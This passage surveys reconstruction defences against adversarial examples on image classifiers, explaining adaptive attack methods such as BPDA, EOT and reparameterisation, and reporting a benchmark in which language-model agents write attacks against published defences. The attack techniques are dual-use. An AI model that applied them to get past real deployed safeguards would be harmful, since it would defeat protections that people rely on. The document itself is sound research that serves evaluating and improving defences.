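# Reconstruction defences against adversarial examples: denoising autoencoders, manifold regularisation, sparse coding and variational inference compared

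## What a reconstruction defence does and what it assumes

A reconstruction defence protects a machine-learning classifier from inputs that someone has altered to fool it. A second model, called the purifier, is trained on ordinary data and rebuilds each input, and the classifier then labels the rebuilt version. Researchers also call the whole method purification. If f is the classifier and g the purifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for an input x, instead of f(x).

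Models used as g include autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then restore it), dictionaries of small image patterns, and generative models that produce new images from random numbers. These defences all rely on the assumption that a model which has learnt the structure of normal data will reproduce the normal part of an input and drop whatever an attacker added.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

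*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with changes too small to see that alter a network's prediction. Other networks also misclassified many of these images, including networks with a different number of layers or different training data. Random noise of the same size changes far fewer predictions, because the effect depends on the direction of the change.

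Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. For an input x that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is any valid input z that lies within a distance ε of x and receives a different label. The distance ε, called the perturbation budget, has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, so that a changed label is a mistake.

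Two norms are commonly used to measure the distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels or slight changes to many. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, typical budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. These budgets define different problems, since a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

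A perturbation budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey.

Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited and does not perfectly match real-world threats, but they defend it as a test. A model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, though success against bounded changes does not guarantee robustness to any others.

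Results are given as clean accuracy, the percentage of inputs the system classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the percentage it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Worst-case accuracy is usually intractable to compute. Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound on it, because a better attack can cause more errors.

### What the attacker knows

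An attacker may know only the classifier f, or both f and the purifier g. The difference matters because an attacker who knows only f will design a perturbation against f(x), while the system computes f(g(x)).

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the standard scale of attacker knowledge. The scale runs from white-box, where the attacker has complete access to the model and its defences, through grey-box and black-box to no-box, where the attacker has no direct access. White-box testing became the norm because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

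Early purification work often aimed for less than white-box robustness. *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2017), which presented MagNet, claimed success in the black-box and grey-box settings but described white-box attacks as intrinsically difficult to resist. To resist grey-box attacks, MagNet used diversity among its models, an idea borrowed from the use of randomness in cryptography.

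Carlini and colleagues reject any test in which the attacker does not know that the defence exists. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. This still allows some secrets. A purifier may draw fresh random numbers for every input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution, but a fixed random vector added to every output is a poor secret because an attacker can work it out from a few queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that even when a defence keeps its weights hidden, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

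The demanding test for f(g(x)) is therefore a white-box adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows both f and g and designs the perturbation to fool the two combined.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to show why this works so well. If the score is w·x, where w is a vector of n weights with average absolute size m, then moving every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the limit on each pixel stays fixed. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after one such step with ε = 0.25.

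Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around x, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

Here y is the correct label, L the loss and Π the operation that returns a point to the allowed region. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss. They also used PGD for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial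 examples generated as training proceeds. The resulting networks reached 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST, and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's robustness. Its step size may be wrong, or the classifier may be so confident that the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid these failures without tuning by the user. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one using the standard loss and the other using a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

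Of 49 deterministic models from published defences, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers reported, and 13 lost more than ten percentage points. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under the PGD variant with the standard loss but 0% under the variant with a rescaling-invariant loss. It had looked robust because its gradients were useless to the first attack, a problem called gradient masking.

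Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. Gradient attacks need further tools, chiefly backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and expectation over transformation (EOT), to work properly on purifiers that are random or hard to differentiate.

### The manifold hypothesis and the two claims

A purifier relies on an assumption about what normal data look like, usually the manifold hypothesis. A 28 × 28 image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, but nearly all points in that space look like static. According to the hypothesis, natural data lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it.

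Measurements broadly support this. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, CIFAR-10, the large photograph collection ImageNet and several other sets, and found values much smaller than the number of pixels. The exact figure is hard to determine. For images of the digit 1, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) cites an expected value between 8 and 11, but the eight estimators it compared gave values from 7.9 to 84.7, with six below 14.

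Images also probably don't lie on a single smooth surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that common image datasets fall into disconnected pieces, that an image's class label is a good guide to which piece it is in, and that the pieces mostly differ in dimension.

Any perturbation can be split into an on-manifold part, which moves along the data manifold, and an off-manifold part, which leaves it. A reconstruction defence assumes that the attacker's perturbation leaves the manifold, and that g returns the input to a point on the manifold close to where it started, or at least to one of the same class.

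There is decent evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) concluded that adversarial examples found without any special constraint leave it, but also studied examples that an attacker constructs to stay on it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximated the manifold with a strongly compressing autoencoder and split PGD perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The off-manifold part was large and hard to interpret, while the on-manifold part was small and made visual sense. For example, when an attack was turning an "8" into a "2", the on-manifold part opened the two loops by darkening the appropriate white segments.

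This evidence is limited, however, because the attacks in that experiment targeted only the classifier. The attacker did not have to get past a purifier, so had no reason to stay on the manifold. "Off-manifold" there also means off the surface that one autoencoder had learnt, which may not be the true data manifold.

It is harder to guarantee that the purifier returns an input to the right place. If images of different classes lie on separate pieces of the data manifold, a perturbed input may end up nearer to another class's piece than to its own. A purifier that returns the nearest natural image will then produce a clean picture of the wrong class, and even a perfect classifier will give the original input the wrong label.

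### A linear example

Both claims are easy to examine when the manifold is flat. Suppose all the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace S of an n-dimensional space, and let P be the orthogonal projection onto S, which sends each point to the nearest point of S. The classifier labels each input x by the sign of the score w·x. The attacker may add to x any perturbation δ with ℓ2 length at most ε.

Without a defence the score shifts by w·δ. The shift is largest when δ points along w, and it then equals ε‖w‖.

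Now use P as the purifier. Clean data pass through unchanged, since Px = x for every x in S, so the defence costs no clean accuracy. For a perturbed input the score is

w·P(x + δ) = w·x + w·Pδ = w·x + (Pw)·δ

where the last step holds because an orthogonal projection is symmetric. The largest possible shift is now ε‖Pw‖. That can never exceed ε‖w‖, because projecting a vector cannot lengthen it.

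How much this helps depends on how much of w lies in S. Suppose the n components of w are random and independent, with mean zero and equal variance. Then ‖w‖² is proportional to n on average and ‖Pw‖² to k, so the maximum shift shrinks to about √(k/n) of its original size. For MNIST-sized images with n = 784, and taking k = 20 for illustration, that is √(20/784), or about 16%. The attacker would need a perturbation more than six times as large to cause the same shift.

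All of that protection comes from removing the part of δ that lies in the 764 directions outside S. If δ lies in S, then Pδ = δ and the projection removes nothing. The best attack on the defended system lies in S, because the shift (Pw)·δ is largest when δ points along Pw, which is in S. An attacker who knows P can therefore use the whole perturbation budget on a δ that the purifier leaves unchanged.

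An attacker who knows only w perturbs the input along w. After projection, this perturbation shifts the score by ε‖Pw‖²/‖w‖, which is about k/n, or 2.6%, of the undefended shift. An attacker who also accounts for the purifier can achieve 16% of the undefended shift. Testing only against the first attacker would therefore overstate the protection about sixfold, even though nothing in this example masks the gradients.

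Assuming that w is random favours the defence. Each step of gradient descent on a linear classifier changes w by a weighted sum of training inputs, so if w starts at zero, it stays in S. Then Pw = w, and the projection gives no protection. It only helps against sensitivity in directions about which the classifier learned nothing from the data, such as sensitivity left over from random starting weights.

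Small neural networks have this kind of leftover sensitivity. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proved that two-layer networks trained on data in a subspace have adversarial perturbations perpendicular to it, and that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights make the network more robust in those directions. Training the classifier differently can therefore sometimes fix this weakness without a purifier. Whether the result extends to curved manifolds is an open problem.

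Real image manifolds are curved, and a curved surface of dimension 20 can spread across many more than 20 flat dimensions. A linear projection would then have to either keep a much larger subspace, which weakens the defence, or discard real image content. A learnt, nonlinear g can follow the surface, but it loses the guarantee from the linear case. The effect of a small perturbation depends on how strongly g's output responds to changes in its input, and a trained network can amplify some changes that a projection would only preserve or shrink.

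### Where the idea came from, and why it attracted interest

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) ran what was probably the first serious trial of a reconstruction defence. They trained autoencoders to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals and placed these autoencoders in front of several classifiers. The autoencoders corrected at least 90% of the errors, even when the adversarial examples came from a different classifier than the one used in training.

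Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together, as one network. The new adversarial examples needed an average distortion of only 0.038 to 0.051, against 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone, so adding the autoencoder had made the system easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. Gu and Rigazio suggested that an autoencoder trained without regard to the classification task has blind spots of its own. They proposed replacing the separate autoencoder with the deep contractive network, a classifier with built-in smoothness.

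Researchers continued to study preprocessing after these experiments. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2018) described the autoencoder as mapping an adversarial example back to the training manifold, and by then several groups were trying more powerful models for the same preprocessing step.

Much of the appeal of reconstruction defences was practical, because they can be placed in front of a large classifier already in service without changing its weights. Adversarial training has to run an attack inside every training step, and it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) objected that adversarial training must also be repeated for every model that needs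 protection. It applied the adversarial training to an autoencoder instead, and reported that the trained autoencoder could directly protect other classifiers with different architectures.

These defences have not solved the underlying problem. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. They add that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

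## How reconstruction defences are attacked and measured

An attacker who knows both the classifier f and the purifier g can treat f(g(x)) as a single function. If g is a neural network, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the original input:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), where u = g(x)

J(x) is the Jacobian of g, a table of how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. Deep-learning libraries compute this product automatically, so PGD runs on the combined system as it does on a classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio used this approach against their own autoencoders in 2014.

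In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, tested a defence meant to remove changes confined to a few pixels. The defence describes an image as a sum of wave patterns and keeps only the strongest ones. Its designers had not tried an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues wrote the compression step in differentiable form and attacked it together with the classifier. Their attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model, so the compression gave no protection.

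### Three causes of gradient masking

Many purifiers have no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking.

The first is shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A graph of its output against its input is a staircase, with zero slope on every step and an undefined slope at every jump. PGD therefore has no direction to follow.

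Stochastic gradients come from defences that use random numbers when they process an input. Two runs on the same image give different gradients, and a change to the image that raises the loss in one run may do little in the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients affect purifiers that rebuild an image in many steps, each starting from the output of the last. The gradient contains a product of Jacobians, one for each step. If every step shrinks the gradient by 10%, only about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps, and if every step enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

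A single purifier can have more than one of these problems. Diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it gradually, are both random and very deep. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty of evaluating them to their internal randomness and the amount of computation a full gradient requires.

In all of these cases the adversarial examples may still exist within the perturbation budget. The attacker only needs another way to find them.

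### Backward pass differentiable approximation

BPDA deals with shattered gradients. At each step of the attack, the attacker runs the real purifier g forwards to get g(x), then runs the classifier on g(x) to get the loss. When computing the gradient, the attacker replaces g with a similar function that has a useful derivative.

For a purifier, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A purifier is supposed to leave normal images almost as they were, so g(x) ≈ x, and the identity is a reasonable approximation. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which gives

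∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y) at u = g(x)

The attacker therefore purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies the resulting step to the unpurified one. In the rounding example, this means replacing the staircase with the diagonal line through it.

BPDA's gradients are slightly inaccurate, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. The real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was either completely ineffective or many times weaker.

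BPDA with the identity defeated JPEG compression and the rounding of pixel values, two of five input transformations that an earlier paper had proposed as defences for ImageNet. The strongest of the five had kept more than 60% accuracy in that paper's tests. Against the new attacks, which also used EOT for random transformations, its accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget the paper considered.

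The identity can also be a poor replacement for the purifier on the backward pass. In the linear example, the exact gradient of the score is Pw, but BPDA with the identity gives w, so the attack is no stronger than one that ignores the purifier. The projection satisfies g(x) = x on clean data, but its Jacobian is far from the identity matrix. Failure of this form of BPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and an attacker who can compute the exact gradient should also try it.

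Memory is the main obstacle to computing exact gradients through long purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed them through a whole diffusion purifier using gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed. This makes the attack fit in memory but run more slowly.

### Expectation over transformation

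For a randomised purifier the attacker can try to raise the average loss over all the random numbers r that the purifier might draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so EOT estimates it from k runs:

∇ₓ E[L(f(gᵣ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(gᵣᵢ(x)), y), for i = 1, …, k

The attacker draws new random numbers at every step. The error in the gradient estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. If the purifier is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA to approximate each of the k gradients.

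One defence in the study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Their attack had overfitted to the fixed set, and expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

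### Reparameterisation

When g runs a long optimisation loop, the attacker may be able to avoid differentiating it. The method is to find a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), and g disappears from the calculation. The attacker searches over z instead of over pixels, and minimises

‖h(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(h(z))

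The first term keeps the new image close to the original x. The second is small when the classifier misclassifies the new image, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

If the purifier finds the nearest image that a generative model can produce, h can be that model. For the flat subspace, h(z) could be Bz, where the columns of the matrix B span the subspace. The search then covers exactly the perturbations that the projection cannot remove.

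Reparameterisation depends on g being an accurate projection. Defense-GAN searches a generator's outputs for the image nearest the input, but the search is imperfect and changes even images that the generator produced. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore had to use BPDA against the actual defence.

### Signs of a masked gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest an attack is failing because of poor gradients:

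- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack should do at least as well, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on its perturbation fails on some inputs. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image altogether.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
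- A much larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

These checks take little effort, and published papers have failed them. One paper reported that a classifier using a discrete encoding of pixel values had 80% robust accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model. Another reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 for a group of classifiers that vote. That budget can turn every image grey, so no classifier could really be that robust. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the group's accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031.

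A defence can pass all five checks and still be weaker than it looks. This happens with the linear projection when the attack ignores the purifier.

### Scoring a randomised purifier

A randomised purifier may lead to the right label in one run and the wrong one in the next, so robust accuracy depends on how many runs the tester makes and how the tester combines them. There are three common rules:

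- **One run.** The tester purifies and classifies the final adversarial example once.
- **Worst of N runs.** The input counts as correct only if all N runs give the right label.
- **Majority vote of N runs.** The system purifies the input N times and outputs the most common label.

Suppose an adversarial example fools the system in 10% of independent runs. It passes a one-run test 90% of the time. It passes all of ten runs with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a vote of ten to fail outright, at least six runs have to be wrong, and the probability of that is

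Σ C(10, j) · 0.1ʲ · 0.9¹⁰⁻ʲ for j = 6, …, 10 ≈ 0.00015

which is about 0.015%. In another 0.15% of votes exactly five runs are wrong, which at worst produces a tie.

Systems that behave very differently can also get the same one-run score. In the table below, the first system is wrong on each image in 10% of runs, while the second is always wrong on a tenth of the images and never wrong on the rest.

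| Scoring rule | Wrong in 10% of runs on every image | Always wrong on 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 90% |
| Worst of ten runs | 35% | 90% |
| Vote of ten runs (ties count as correct) | 99.985% | 90% |

Testing with a single run is suitable when a system processes each input once and the attacker cannot retry, as in a single scan of a fixed batch of files. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) call single-run testing statistically invalid because it cannot measure how often a given input succeeds. Averaging over a large test set gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but cannot distinguish the two systems in the table.

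Scoring a defence by the worst of N runs suits an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), give logging in as an example and prove that a tester who makes fewer than M runs per input cannot get an unbiased estimate of the risk from M submissions. A login system might block the attacker after about ten attempts, but Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so N has no natural limit. An input that works 10% of the time has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 44 attempts.

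The worst-of-N rule also lowers clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that one diffusion purifier classified 90.98% of unperturbed images correctly on average, but only 76.56% under this rule. Robust accuracy under the rule therefore needs to be compared with clean accuracy under the same rule, or the purifier's ordinary mistakes will be attributed to the attack.

A majority vote changes the defence as well as the scoring, so it only fits a deployment that actually purifies every input N times, which takes more computation. In the example, an attacker who keeps resubmitting the input has an even chance of success after about seven attempts against a one-run system, and after about 4,700 against a vote of ten. But voting weakens the defence when an attack succeeds in well over half of the runs. An input that fools 80% of single runs fools a vote of ten about 97% of the time.

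Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also reported results under a rule that favours the defender, where an attack on a randomised defence succeeds only if the classifier is wrong on all ten runs. Their attack on random resizing still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

Researchers still disagreed in 2025 about how to treat randomness, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. AutoAttack includes a version for randomised models, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* questions whether that version is reliable for diffusion purifiers.

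### The case studies of 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed these methods while re-testing nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Among the purifiers, PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy under attack and Defense-GAN kept 55%.

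The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their reported robustness. The encoding of pixel values mentioned above had also been combined with adversarial training, with a reported robust accuracy of 80%. The new attacks reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The attack used in training had been too weak, so the classifier had learned to resist only weak attacks.

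Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the original papers had tested most of them with adaptive attacks.

The attacks needed no new techniques. In many cases, the original testers had reused an attack designed for another defence or maximised a loss that did not reliably indicate whether the attack was succeeding. One defence, for example, flagged images whose classifier scores changed unusually when it added random noise. Standard attacks produced images that were either more or less sensitive to noise than normal ones, so strengthening the attacks did not help. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a perturbation that made an image's scores match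 those of a clean image from another class. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and adding EOT reduced it to 0%.

Another defence deliberately made the classifier's output change sharply under tiny changes to the input. An attack that averaged over 20,000 small random perturbations smoothed out these changes to get a usable gradient, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. This makes purifiers hard to compare. A standard attack gives comparable results but may miss a particular defence's weakness, while the success of a tailored attack depends on the skill and persistence of the person who designs it.

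### Automating the attacks with language models

Language models can automate attacks in a different way, by reading a defence's code and writing an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this on 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. The model receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a set budget. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy, so a successful attack may not break the defence completely.

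General-purpose coding agents did not break any of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in four stages, and on the 51 research implementations its best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, progressed as follows:

1. It got the defence running in a usable form in 31 cases.
2. It made the defence differentiable in 22.
3. It built a working single-step attack in 13.
4. It built a successful iterative attack in 11, or about 21%.

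Most failures at the second stage involved a non-differentiable component with no obvious replacement. In one case the model made up a gradient by summing the input pixels. When a defence had gradients but they were not useful for the attack, the model never found a correct fix. It was therefore weakest at the skills needed to attack purifiers.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in a later version, presented that July. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the exercises, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%, respectively. The low score on research code is partly due to software compatibility problems. In the earlier tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of TensorFlow, largely because the models kept calling functions that version lacked.

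These results weaken the claim of Tramèr and colleagues but do not overturn it. An agent that writes a new attack for each defence is doing the tailoring they thought necessary, and it succeeds in 37% of realistic cases. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a model might have seen in training, though giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its success rate much. The scores are more than a year old, and coding agents have improved considerably since then, so current models would probably do better. An agent's failure to break a purifier is still poor evidence of robustness, because a human expert may find an attack that the agent missed.

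## Denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder that simply copied its input would be useless as a purifier, because it would copy the perturbation as well. A denoising autoencoder learns from damaged inputs instead. For each training image x, the trainer makes a corrupted version x̃, usually by adding random noise, and adjusts a network r so that r(x̃) comes as close as possible to the original x. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel, training minimises the average squared error

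(1/N) · Σ ‖r(xₙ + σzₙ) − xₙ‖²

where N is the number of images and each zₙ is a fresh set of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The finished network then serves as the purifier g.

An attacker's perturbation is not random noise, so a denoising autoencoder can remove random noise well and still be a poor defence. Working out what an ideal denoiser would do shows which perturbations it could remove.

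### The ideal denoiser and the score

Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image x̃. The guess with the smallest average squared error is their mean, weighted by how probable each one is, so the ideal denoiser is r(x̃) = E[x | x̃]. This mean is closely related to p_σ, the probability density of noisy images:

p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) · N(x̃; x, σ²I) dx

Here p is the density of clean images and N(x̃; x, σ²I) is the density of Gaussian noise centred on x. The gradient of N with respect to x̃ is N multiplied by (x − x̃)/σ². Taking the gradient of both sides and dividing by p_σ(x̃) therefore gives ∇log p_σ(x̃) on the left and (E[x | x̃] − x̃)/σ² on the right. In other words,

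r(x̃) − x̃ = σ² ∇log p_σ(x̃)

The gradient on the right is called the score, and it points towards more probable inputs. An ideal denoiser therefore moves every input towards higher probability, and moves it further where the gradient is larger.

A trained network only approximates this. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier proof of the relation for very small noise, and warn that it may fail far from the data manifold because training rarely samples points there. With larger noise, the network learns useful directions further from the manifold, but the distribution it learns is also more blurred.

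Training with large noise also exposes the network to images far noisier than the adversarial examples it has to repair. Gaussian noise in n dimensions has a length of about σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25, this is about 13.9, or eight times the maximum length of a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A network trained only at σ = 0.25 therefore largely extrapolates when given nearly clean images. Designers can use less noise or, as in diffusion models, train at many noise levels.

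### Which perturbations a denoiser removes

The ideal denoiser has a simple formula when the data are Gaussian. Suppose that along one direction the data have mean zero and standard deviation s. The denoiser then multiplies the input's component in that direction by

s² / (s² + σ²)

It treats a perturbation the same way. With σ = 0.25, the results are as follows.

| Spread of the data, s | Share of a perturbation that remains |
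|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 4% |
| 0 | 0% |

This is a gradual version of the projection in the linear example, which kept some directions intact and removed the rest. The denoiser nearly erases any perturbation along directions in which natural images hardly vary, which correspond to the off-manifold directions. An attacker who knows the denoiser can concentrate the perturbation along directions in which images vary a lot, which correspond to the on-manifold directions, and keep 94% of its effect.

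Increasing the noise level σ shrinks the perturbation further, but it shrinks natural detail in the same direction by the same factor. Halving a perturbation along a direction where the data have spread s = 1 requires σ = 1. At that noise level, every direction with a smaller spread loses more than half of its natural content, including fine texture that a classifier may need.

### MagNet

In *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Chen wanted MagNet to make no assumptions about how attacks work, so they trained its autoencoders only on normal images. MagNet handles an input x in four steps:

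1. An autoencoder rebuilds x, and a detector measures the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖. If the error is above a threshold, the system rejects x as adversarial.
2. On CIFAR-10, two further detectors compare the classifier's output probabilities for x with those for ae(x), and reject x if they differ too much.
3. If x passes, another autoencoder, called the reformer, rebuilds it.
4. The classifier labels the rebuilt image.

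The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, which take an image far from the manifold, and the reformer to repair small ones. Meng and Chen set the detection thresholds using only normal images. On MNIST, they allowed each detector to wrongly reject at most 0.1% of these images.

In the step 2 comparison, a very confident classifier gives almost all the probability to one class for both images, which hides any difference between them. MagNet therefore divides the classifier's raw scores by 10 in one detector and by 40 in the other before converting them to probabilities.

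The networks were small. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder had only three convolutional layers and did not reduce the image's resolution. Meng and Chen trained it to remove noise with σ = 0.025, which has an L2 norm of about 1.4, close to that of an ordinary adversarial perturbation. They trained the MNIST autoencoders on clean images without added noise.

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet with attacks aimed at the classifier alone. On MNIST it scored above 99% against nine of ten attacks and 92.0% against the tenth, while clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10 the scores ranged from 76.3% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

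Many of the CIFAR-10 scores are higher than the clean accuracy because Meng and Chen counted an adversarial example as a success for MagNet if the system either labelled it correctly or rejected it. This also explains why some larger attacks did worse. MagNet scored 96.0% against an iterative attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.010 but 99.9% with a budget of 0.025, probably because larger changes are easier to detect. Some of the MNIST attacks were also very weak. One had a budget of 0.005 and left even the undefended classifier with 96.8% accuracy.

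When Meng and Chen attacked the reformer and classifier together, every adversarial example succeeded. They responded by hiding which reformer was in use. They trained eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, with a loss that rewarded them for producing different outputs, and the system picked one at random for each test. An attack designed for one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about 0% when the system picked that one, but accuracy stayed above 90% when it picked another. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%.

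That figure is nearly what chance alone would produce, since the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight and seven-eighths of 92.5% is 81%. Attacks on a single autoencoder transferred poorly to the others in this test, but Meng and Chen did not try an attack on all eight at once. They acknowledged that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak.

### The attack on MagNet

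Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted MagNet's condition that the attacker does not know the autoencoders' weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for an image x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ ℓ_class + d · Σ ℓ_detect

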